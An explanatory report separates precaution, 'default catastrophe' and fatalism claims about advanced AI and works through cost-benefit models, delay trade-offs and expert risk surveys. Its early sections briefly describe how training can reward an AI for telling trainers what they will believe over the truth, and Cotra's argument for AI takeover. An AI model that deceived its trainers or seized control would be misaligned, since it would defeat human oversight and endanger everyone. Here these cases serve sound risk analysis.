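# Precaution about advanced AI and the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome

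## Three claims about AI catastrophe that get confused

In this report, an AI catastrophe is an event in which advanced AI causes human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Researchers have discussed the possibility for decades, and it became a subject of wider public debate after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Company heads, scientists, politicians and campaigners have since taken positions on it. Some people say the danger justifies protective steps now. Others say catastrophe is the probable result of building very capable AI the way companies build it today. Still others have concluded that nothing anyone does will make a difference. These are separate claims supported by different evidence, but listeners regularly mistake one for another.

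Inconsistent vocabulary causes some of the confusion. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that both critics and proponents use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" risk interchangeably. They define existential risk as human extinction, but note that philosophers such as Toby Ord also include a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. Defining catastrophe as extinction or permanent loss of control puts it somewhere between these two definitions. It would include a future in which everyone survives and lives comfortably under machines they can never overrule.

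Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Many leading AI companies say they intend to build it within about a decade, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend. Holden Karnofsky explains simply how this could arise in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* (2022). A trainer puts questions to a system and rewards the answers that seem good. On some questions the trainer is wrong, and so penalises the true answer and rewards a false but agreeable one. Over many rounds, this favours a system that works out what the trainer will believe over one that tells the truth. Karnofsky uses "aim" in the sense that a chess computer aims at checkmate when it picks moves that fit a plan ending in checkmate, and does not mean anything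 like human desire.

Catastrophe could also happen in other ways, for instance if somebody used AI to make a biological weapon. But writers on AI risk worry more about misaligned AI, as Swoboda and colleagues observe, and most disputes over the three claims concern that case.

### Precaution, default and fatalism

The precaution claim is that the risk of catastrophe is serious enough to justify certain protective steps now. For example, someone makes this claim if they put the chance of catastrophe at one in fifty and want companies to pay for outside safety tests before releasing a new system.

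Its best-known expression is the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and lists pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same rank. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award for computer science, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sentence contains no probability, date or remedy, so people who put the chance of extinction at one in a hundred and people who put it at nine in ten can both sign it. Governments, after all, prepare for pandemics and nuclear war without believing that either is the most likely outcome.

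The sentence's lack of detail made a broad coalition possible, but it is also a weakness, because signing commits nobody to any particular step or sacrifice. The Center also went beyond the sentence when publicising it. The headline of its press release puts the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about the size of the danger, while the signatories had agreed only on how much priority it deserves.

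The default claim is that catastrophe will probably happen if companies build advanced AI on the present course, without special countermeasures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, make this claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that sufficiently capable systems will develop goals that conflict with human survival and will win the conflict. The title omits a condition, stated in the book and quoted by Lawfare, that somebody builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI.

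In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares explain how they want readers to take the book's title. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. The person shouting knows that a doctor might conceivably save the friend, but the warning is still a fair description of what drinking poison does, and they shout it because the friend can still put the vial down.

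Fatalism is the belief that nothing anyone can do will change whether the catastrophe happens. Philosophers have debated similar beliefs since antiquity. Today, an engineer might stop following the subject because she thinks that rival governments will build superintelligence whatever anyone says and that no method could ever control it. Fatalism differs from extreme pessimism, though the two are easy to confuse. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 95% but thinks a treaty would lower it to 50% is not a fatalist, because they believe the treaty would make a difference.

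### Four meanings of "default"

In software, a default is the setting that stays in force until somebody changes it. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra uses the word in much this way. Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), calls a takeover by AI systems the "best-guess default absent specific efforts to prevent it". The argument has three assumptions:

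- Companies race to train the most powerful systems they can.
- A training method that relies on human feedback across many kinds of task keeps working as the systems grow.
- Companies put real work into everyday safety, but take only the basic and obvious steps against a takeover.

Given all three assumptions, Cotra thinks a takeover is more likely than not. However, Cotra adopts the assumptions about racing and weak safety effort to show what countermeasures would have to achieve, "not because I believe they are true". So "default" here means what happens if nobody makes a special effort, and a person can accept the whole argument while expecting people to make that effort.

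Someone who hears that extinction is the default outcome may naturally take this as a forecast that extinction is the most likely outcome, all things considered. Such a forecast already accounts for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence, the chance that governments step in, and luck. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) presents the book's thesis as the claim that loss of control is the "default outcome" of building superhuman AI, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for a forecast. But Yudkowsky and Soares attach a condition in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, where they say people will very probably die if the international community does not intervene.

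The same ambiguity affects P(doom), a person's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), an article in The Atlantic, recounts that asking people for their P(doom) became almost common in and beyond Silicon Valley. People often answer without saying what response to the danger they assume.

"Default" can also mean what happens if the present course continues. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Karnofsky compares this to asking where a ship is pointed now, before asking where it will end up. His analysis assumes today's training methods, a world otherwise like today's, and no specific countermeasures. Under those assumptions, continuing the present course is the same as making no special effort. The two differ once companies or governments act on the danger, because their actions become part of the present course. The present course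 also changes from year to year, so readers in 2026 have to check whether a claim made about it in 2022 still applies.

Finally, people use "default" for whatever one should assume until somebody shows the contrary, as a court presumes innocence. The Future of Life Institute takes this approach in its statement, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The statement has 71,390 signatures. According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the signatories range from Hinton to Steve Bannon. They need only believe that the burden of proof lies with the builders, not that superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

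Anthropic applied a similar rule to a much smaller question in May 2025. It released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, called ASL-3, against theft of the model and its use in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined that the model needed them. Its policy requires the stricter standard when a model reaches a danger threshold, or when the company has not yet established that the model falls well short of one. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if further testing showed they were unnecessary.

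Some people make the opposite presumption and treat AI as safe until somebody demonstrates a danger. Neither presumption is a probability estimate. The choice between them depends heavily on how bad each kind of mistake would be, so two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about who has the burden of proof.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how far these meanings can diverge. Suppose the chance that somebody builds superintelligence is 0.7, and that there is no AI catastrophe without it. If somebody builds it and nobody makes a special effort to keep it safe, the chance of catastrophe is 0.6. If somebody builds it, the chance that people make an adequate effort is also 0.6, and with that effort the chance of catastrophe falls to 0.1.

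If somebody builds it, catastrophe can follow either from neglect or in spite of adequate effort:

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30

Multiplying by the chance that anyone builds it gives the overall figure:

0.7 × 0.30 = 0.21

A person with these beliefs can truthfully say both that catastrophe is the default, since it is more likely than not if nobody makes a special effort, and that it is unlikely, since its overall chance is about one in five. This person might answer 0.6, 0.30 or 0.21 when asked for a P(doom), so an interviewer might report a disagreement between two people who hold the same views but answered different questions. Actual estimates of the risk from misaligned AI range from about 1% to about 99%. Karnofsky finds this spread unsurprising given how much is unknown, including how seriously people will take the danger by the time such systems arrive.

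In this example, catastrophe would not be the most likely outcome overall even if nobody made an adequate effort, because its probability would be 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. Someone who expected complete neglect would have to put the chance of building superintelligence above five in six to get a probability above one half.

The risk on the present course has to be estimated separately. Suppose current safety work, continued at its present level, would reduce the chance of catastrophe once advanced AI is built from 0.6 to 0.45. Catastrophe would then be the default if nobody made a special effort, but not on the present course. None of these figures settles the burden of proof, since one regulator might accept a remaining risk of 0.1 after the best available effort and another might find it unacceptable.

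### What follows from what

The precaution claim does not entail the default claim. Suppose that, in the example, a law would raise the chance of adequate effort from 0.6 to 0.7, lowering the overall chance of catastrophe from 0.21 to 0.175. Whether that reduction justifies the law depends on the law's drawbacks and on how bad the catastrophe would be. The law can be justified even if catastrophe is not probable.

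Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, reasons in this way in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He supports chip export controls and some regulation, and writes that nothing in the essay "is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". He also says that humanity's odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. That conditional statement does not by itself deny the default claim, and someone who accepted every number in the example could make it too. Amodei does deny the default claim elsewhere in the essay, where he rejects the idea that misalignment is inevitable "or even probable, from first principles".

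People who believe both that superintelligence poses a large risk and that catastrophe is the default outcome tend to treat these as one claim. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* (2025), a blog post about the Future of Life Institute's statement, opens by declaring that superintelligence poses large existential risks and then adds "Also known as: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", which is the title of a book. But a risk can be large without being probable. The post calls for nobody to build superintelligence until the risk is very low, and a 10% chance of everyone dying would presumably be too high. Treating the two claims as one may lead readers who doubt the book to reject the prohibition too, even though the case for the prohibition rests on a much weaker claim.

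The default claim also does not entail fatalism. It is a claim about what will probably happen under certain conditions, and people can sometimes change those conditions. The publisher of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes humanity as on a path to extinction but adds that it is "not too late to change course". The publisher also notes that both men signed the 2023 Statement. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* nevertheless describes Soares and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as drifting toward "a sort of fatalism". They may have been gloomy, but both were still campaigning to prevent catastrophe, which suggests they believed it could be prevented.

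The default claim does not settle which precaution to take either. Soares has given up on alignment research, the attempt to build AI systems that reliably pursue intended aims, and now asks the world to stop building instead, as Kaste reported for NPR in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (2025). Cotra also thought takeover was the likely result of racing ahead with weak safeguards, but wrote partly to prepare for a discussion of better ones. Choosing between a halt and a research programme requires a judgement about which would work, and the default claim does not supply one. Nor does it guarantee that any precaution is worth taking, since a person could think catastrophe probable and still find that every available remedy would be useless or do more harm than good.

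Fatalism, by contrast, does settle the question of precaution. The reason to take a protective step is risk reduction, the amount by which the step lowers the probability of catastrophe, and a fatalist believes this amount is zero for every step. In the example, the fatalist thinks that the 0.6 and the 0.1 are really the same number, and that nobody can change the 0.7. The argument holds whether the shared number is high or low. A fatalist can still have other reasons to act, though these are not reasons to expect the step to prevent the catastrophe. Protecting models against theft is useful even if it does nothing about extinction, and some people will keep resisting a disaster they think certain because they feel they owe it to others.

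Amodei calls the belief in inevitable doom both false and self-fulfilling, and the example roughly shows how it could be both. If everyone who might have made an adequate effort became a fatalist and gave up, the overall chance of catastrophe would double from 0.21 to 0.42, even though the effort would have worked.

A reader can end up close to fatalism by accepting the pessimistic half of each side's argument. Amodei thinks that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is untenable because if some companies or countries hold back, others will carry on. Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. Someone who accepts both claims has almost nothing left to try, but neither side endorses the combination. Amodei thinks developers can make the systems safe enough as they go, and Yudkowsky and Soares think governments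 can stop superintelligence from being built.

### Who holds which combination

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, comes close to rejecting all three claims. In an interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, Mitchell calls the idea of AI destroying humanity very unlikely and speculative, and objects that focusing single-mindedly on it distracts from more important problems.

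Elon Musk has expressed resignation to a bad outcome from AI without claiming that catastrophe is the default. At the launch of the chatbot Grok 4 in July 2025, he predicted that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but said he was "somewhat reconciled" to a bad outcome and wanted at least to be alive to see it (Fortune, 2025). Being reconciled to an outcome is weaker than believing that nobody can prevent it, so his remark is close to fatalism but does not amount to it.

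Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), goes further and argues in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025) that succession from humans to AI is inevitable. If succession means that people permanently lose control of the future, he is a fatalist about catastrophe as defined here. But he does not regard succession as a catastrophe, which gives him another reason to want no precautions against it.

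| Precaution claim | Default claim | Fatalism | Nearest real holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Amodei |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yudkowsky and Soares |
| No | No | No | Mitchell |
| No | Yes | No | No obvious public example |
| No | No | Yes | Musk, loosely |
| No | Yes | Yes | Sutton, if succession counts as catastrophe |

The table omits the two combinations of fatalism with the precaution claim because a fatalist believes that no precaution would reduce the risk. The unnamed row is consistent, though uncomfortable. Someone might hold it if they thought that catastrophe was probable on the present course and that only a worldwide surveillance state could prevent it, but preferred to risk the catastrophe.

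## Working out how likely a catastrophe must be to justify a precaution

The law in the example above would lower the overall chance of catastrophe from 0.21 to 0.175. Economists have a standard way to work out whether such a reduction is worth its cost.

Call the loss L and the cost of the precaution C. If the chance of catastrophe without the precaution is p, the expected loss is pL, the loss multiplied by its chance. With the precaution the chance falls to q, but people also pay C, so the total is qL + C. The precaution is worth taking when qL + C is less than pL, which is the same as:

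(p − q) × L > C

Here p − q is the risk reduction, so a precaution is worth taking when its risk reduction times the loss exceeds its cost.

US agencies that write safety rules value a life at around $10 million, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones reports in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). At that value, 8 billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion. A step costing $1 trillion is then worth taking only if it cuts the risk by more than 1 in 80,000. For a step costing $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year, the cut must be more than 1 in 800. The law in the example cuts the risk by 3.5 percentage points, so it would be worth any cost below $2.8 quadrillion.

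The starting risk matters in the rule only because the risk that remains after the precaution is subtracted from it. Suppose catastrophe is 99% likely and a $1 trillion treaty would leave it 99% likely. The treaty would be worth nothing as protection against catastrophe, because it would not reduce the risk. A treaty that halved a 1% risk would be worth up to $400 trillion.

The starting risk does limit how much risk a step can remove. A step that removes a fraction f of the risk is worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe is above C/(fL). That threshold is 1 in 8,000 for a $1 trillion programme that removes a tenth of the risk, 1 in 80 for a $100 trillion programme that removes a tenth, and 1 in 8 for a $100 trillion programme that removes only a hundredth. The probability needed to justify a precaution therefore depends on its cost and on how much of the risk it removes.

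The $80 quadrillion figure is rough. It reflects American incomes, and valuing each life at $1 million would make all these thresholds ten times higher. It is also based on what people pay to avoid small risks, and nobody could pay hundreds of years of world output to avoid a large one. It doesn't cover a permanent loss of control that everyone survives. It also leaves out everyone not yet born, and counting them would raise the figure and lower the thresholds.

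Leaving them out may be a political advantage. Longtermism is the view that people today should give great weight to the very long-run future. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley point out that one prominent longtermist argument goes too far, because it implies that the present generation should make extreme sacrifices to reduce existential risk. They think democratic governments cannot base policy on that argument, but that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already shows governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

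### How much risk to accept in exchange for growth

Stopping AI would also deprive people of any benefits it would have brought. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), Jones asks how much risk of extinction is worth accepting for those benefits.

In the simpler of two models, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, compared with the usual 2% in the United States, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use it. Another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption (the 10% growth divided by the 1% risk). For an average American today, a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. That multiple rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so at some point society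 should stop using AI.

When society should stop running the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called risk aversion. If risk aversion is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. The ratio then climbs so slowly that society should run the AI for 40 years, making everyone 55 times richer and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. If risk aversion is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and society should stop after four and a half years, with a 57% gain in consumption and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never switch the AI on in either case, because the ratio is already six and the limit falls to five (ten divided by two). Jones calls these yearly risks "completely made up".

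In the other model, society takes the risk only once, when it adopts AI. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking, first if AI only speeds up growth and then if it also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. One version assumes that AI immediately delivers infinite consumption.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
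|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At a risk aversion of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth hardly raises the acceptable risk, but longer lives raise it a great deal, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. Two people who both put the risk at 10% could therefore disagree about going ahead because only one of them expects AI to cure diseases.

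Caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on how much AI improves health. With a risk aversion of 2, infinite consumption and a much lower discount on the future, the acceptable risk falls to 3.1% if AI does nothing for health and rises to 91.2% if it halves the death rate.

These cutoffs assume that society must adopt AI now or never. Jones acknowledges that it might be better to wait until safety work has lowered the risk. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* to allow for pauses and for economic growth without advanced AI, and finds that such growth weakens the case for accepting high risks. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and they would want lower cutoffs.

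### How much to spend on safety

In the 2025 paper, Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. The paper starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Jones does not claim that this was the right amount. But if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person, about $85,000.

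How much of this it makes sense to spend depends on what the money achieves. Jones's baseline has four main assumptions:

- The chance of extinction is 1% over ten years if nobody spends anything on reducing it.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part.
- Future generations count for nothing.

With these inputs, the model gives an optimal budget of 15.8% of output a year for the decade, which would leave a risk of 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the inputs drawn at random, including risks from 0% to 2%. The optimal budget averaged 8.1% of output. It was zero in 33% of the runs, typically because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

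In Jones's approximate test, spending nothing is best when the product of three numbers is below 1. The numbers are the share of the removable risk that spending a year's output would eliminate (0.5 in the baseline), the number of years until the danger arrives (10), and the amount people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, in years of income (0.6). The baseline product is 3, but it would fall below 1 if the risk were 0.1%, or if spending could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half.

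However, these budgets seem to fail the simple rule of risk reduction times loss. On the baseline assumptions, spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of a percentage point of risk. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person, but it would cost $85,000. The discrepancy appears to come from the units in the March 2025 version of the paper, which measures spending against ten years of income but the value of life against one year of consumption. Correcting this would cut the test result from 3 to 0.3, and the best baseline budget would be zero.

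There is still a good case for spending if the risk is larger than Jones assumes or if the money reduces it by more. At a starting risk of 10%, spending the same year's output would remove 2.5 percentage points of risk, worth $250,000 a person. A programme costing a thousandth of a year's output, or $85 a person, would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about 1 in 118,000. The most useful safety measures may well be this cheap. But nobody has measured how much risk a given sum removes, and the conclusion depends on that at least as much as on the size of the risk.

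### Pascal's mugging

Some critics say working on AI safety means falling for a Pascal's mugging. In that thought experiment, a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. The promise is almost certainly false, but the stranger can always name a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh the loss of the wallet. Most people think it would be foolish to hand the wallet over. Defenders of AI safety often answer that their work cannot be a Pascal's mugging because P(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, is high.

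Elliott Thornley, who co-wrote *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argued in 2026 that both sides are mistaken. Suppose God will toss a coin at the end of time, sending everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. Hell is 50% likely, but handing over the wallet would still be foolish, because it would almost certainly not affect the toss. The case for acting depends on the chance that one's own act averts the disaster, and a high P(doom) does not show that this chance is high. The treaty that leaves a 99% risk at 99% illustrates the same point.

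Thornley nevertheless thinks the chance is large enough for most people who might work on the problem. The outcome is still very uncertain, and almost anyone is within about four social connections of a president or the head of an AI company, so they can influence such leaders indirectly.

That is a weak estimate. If each person in a chain of four had a 1 in 100 chance of persuading the next, the message would get through one time in 100 million. If the last person then had a 1 in 1,000 chance of averting the catastrophe, the whole effort would be worth about $800,000 at $10 million a life, which is less than many people earn in a career. Slightly better odds at each step would make it worth much more. Someone close to a decision-maker has a much stronger case for trying than someone four steps away.

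Other people replied that the argument is usually about what governments should do. A government may well be able to avert a catastrophe that no individual could, and in that case a high P(doom) is a reasonable answer to the charge of Pascal's mugging. Thornley agreed, but still thought it was a bad answer to give somebody choosing a career.

Small contributions can also add up. If 10,000 people together lower the risk by one percentage point, each of them lowers it by one in a million on average, which saves 8,000 lives in expectation. It would be odd to call each contribution a Pascal's mugging when the whole project is clearly worthwhile. People already act on chances this small. Airline pilots train for engine failures that most of them will never face, and people vote in large elections where each has perhaps a one in a million chance of deciding the result.

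A more troublesome reply is that trying to prevent a catastrophe may help cause it. People who work on AI safety disagree about which of their colleagues' projects are making things worse. Thornley accepts that one has to subtract the chance of causing a catastrophe from the chance of averting one. When both chances are about one in a million, a person could easily misjudge which is larger.

The Pascal's mugging objection applies more strongly to longtermist arguments that rest on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Those arguments depend on a tiny probability that such a future comes about, and a high P(doom) makes that probability even smaller. The $80 quadrillion figure avoids this problem because it counts only people already alive.

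### The cost of waiting

Some precautions lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the 8 billion alive. If advanced AI would prevent those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in 60 million deaths, and the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to save as many people alive today, in expectation, as it lost. At $10 million a life, those deaths amount to a loss of $600 trillion, so a year's delay is far more expensive than almost any research programme.

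The exact threshold is lower, because the people who die during the delay would have been saved only if AI had turned out well. If q is the probability of catastrophe after the delay, the delay has to reduce the risk by 0.75 × (1 − q) percentage points. At a 50% risk, that is less than 0.4 points. If AI would prevent only half of the deaths, the threshold is halved.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher long known for warning about AI risk, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease rather than to Russian roulette (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026). He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, they might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old indefinitely and live about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching increases life expectancy as long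 as the chance of extinction is below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

But there is also the option of launching later, when safety research has lowered the risk. The best delay then depends on how quickly the risk falls. These are some of Bostrom's results when a year of life counts the same whenever it comes:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
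|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The falls in risk are relative, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% down to 18%. Waiting makes little sense when safety research is making no progress, and a long wait is unnecessary when progress is very fast. But the results depend heavily on the assumptions. For example, discounting the future at 3% a year raises the best delay for a 50% risk falling by 1% a year from zero to 29 years.

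Bostrom's treatment of deaths matters even more for moderate risks. His model converts a life expectancy of 40 years into a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, or 2.5%. The actual death rate is less than a third of that, because most people alive are young or middle-aged. Using 0.75% instead lengthens the best delay for a 20% risk falling by 10% a year from eight months to about eleven years. The true answer is somewhat shorter, since the death rate among people now living will rise as they age, but the model clearly exaggerates the harm of a short delay.

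Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system. In many of the paper's scenarios, it is therefore best to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Bostrom warns that a pause could come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, drive the work into military programmes, or become a permanent ban. Bostrom says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

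The earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk from AI with the risk of other disasters that accumulates while people wait. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to take, and found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

Much of the criticism of Bostrom's paper concerns two restrictions: it considers only people now alive, and mostly only the length and quality of their lives. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to both and, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. Häggström also complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anybody takes such a gamble on their behalf.

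Several people raised related objections in comments on the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Bostrom posted for discussion. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, said that a count of healthy years leaves out people's wishes for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Oliver Habryka argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Another commenter noted that the model omits outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude.

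Bostrom answered that they were judging one part of an analysis as if it were the whole. He thinks the view that only existing people matter may have a place in a more complex view and is worth working out separately, but he does not hold it himself. He also argued that governments in practice behave more as if they served their present citizens than all possible future people. That may be true, but a government that gave future people even a modest weight would accept longer delays. Bostrom's earlier work showed that very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely.

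### Whether the size of a small risk matters

Many people who worry about AI see little point in arguing over whether the risk is 2% or 20%. The online essay *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that anything above 1% already makes AI the most important existential risk, because nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers all seem less likely to end humanity. A more precise estimate between 1% and 99% would then change little, since people should try as many promising projects as they can anyway. Others go further and say that people should treat even a 1% chance of extinction as a certainty.

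A commenter who works on setting priorities disagreed strongly, and said that credible figures would be worth more than billions of dollars spent on reducing the risk. Such figures help determine how much money each problem gets and how long a company should hold back a system for testing. They can even determine whether a policy does good or harm. For example, a government deciding whether to race a rival to build advanced AI has to compare the danger of an accident with the danger of the rival getting there first, and whether racing looks sensible or reckless may depend on how likely each is.

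The essay's author replied that the size of the change matters more than the starting point, and that cutting the risk from 10% to 1% or from 99% to 90% would each make the expected value of the future ten times greater. Only the cut from 99% to 90% does that, by raising the chance of survival from 1% to 10%. The cut from 10% to 1% raises it from 90% to 99%, which increases the expected value by a tenth. But each cut would save 720 million lives in expectation, so the author is right that the starting point makes no difference when the risk falls by the same number of percentage points.

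But people usually have to estimate the risk reduction from the risk itself. Suppose a $1 trillion research programme would remove a tenth of the risk. The programme is worth $80 trillion if the risk is 1% and $4 quadrillion if it is 50%. Governments should pay for it either way, so the essay is right that the exact risk hardly matters for a precaution this cheap.

Now suppose a worldwide pause of one year would also remove a tenth of the risk, and that AI would end the 60 million deaths a year if it caused no catastrophe. At a risk of 1%, the pause would save 8 million lives in expectation and lose nearly 60 million. At a risk of 50%, it would save 400 million and lose about 33 million. The lives saved and lost are equal at a risk of about 7%, so two people who put the risk at 2% and 20% should disagree about the pause, even though both think the danger is serious. Someone who treated a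 1% risk as a certainty would support the pause even though it would do far more harm than good in expectation.

The exact figure also matters when precautions would be paid for from the same budget. Suppose a foundation can afford only one of two programmes. One would save a million lives in expectation by preventing pandemics, and the other would remove a hundredth of the risk from AI. If the AI risk is 1%, the AI programme would save 800,000 lives in expectation, so the foundation should choose the pandemic programme. At 2%, the AI programme would save 1.6 million and should be chosen instead.

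## Choosing precautions when no probability can be trusted

The foundation in the last example had to know whether the risk from AI was 1% or 2%. Published estimates are much too far apart to settle that. Researchers have collected median estimates from below 1% to about 50%, depending on whom they asked and how.

### How far the estimates spread

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports predictions collected in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Each researcher got one of three questions at random. The general question was how likely AI is to wipe out humanity or disempower it in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. The second covered only the next 100 years, and the third specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause. Hanania reproduces the results of a survey of AI researchers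 from December 2024.

The newest expert figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel for the chance of an AI catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The panel answered once for a world where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and once for a world where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. In 2022, the institute ran a tournament that compared AI experts with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on shorter-range questions. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* summarises the tournament's results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered a question adapted from the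 general one.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through inability to control AI | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or extreme disempowerment | 10% |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, slow progress | 2% |
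| AI experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, rapid progress | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Harvard audience | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% |

Some of the spread arises because the estimates are for different outcomes. A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity might leave the survivors in charge, and people could lose control of the future without anybody dying. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets a lower threshold, defining a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. MIT Sloan reports that experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to reach that threshold on current trajectories, and five even with reasonable mitigations. A reader could mistake those figures for estimates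 of P(doom), but they also count much smaller disasters.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. Those who go to an evening event about AI and extinction are presumably more worried than most, and the organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12%. Even among the researchers in the December 2024 survey, a quarter answered 1% or below and a quarter answered 25% or above.

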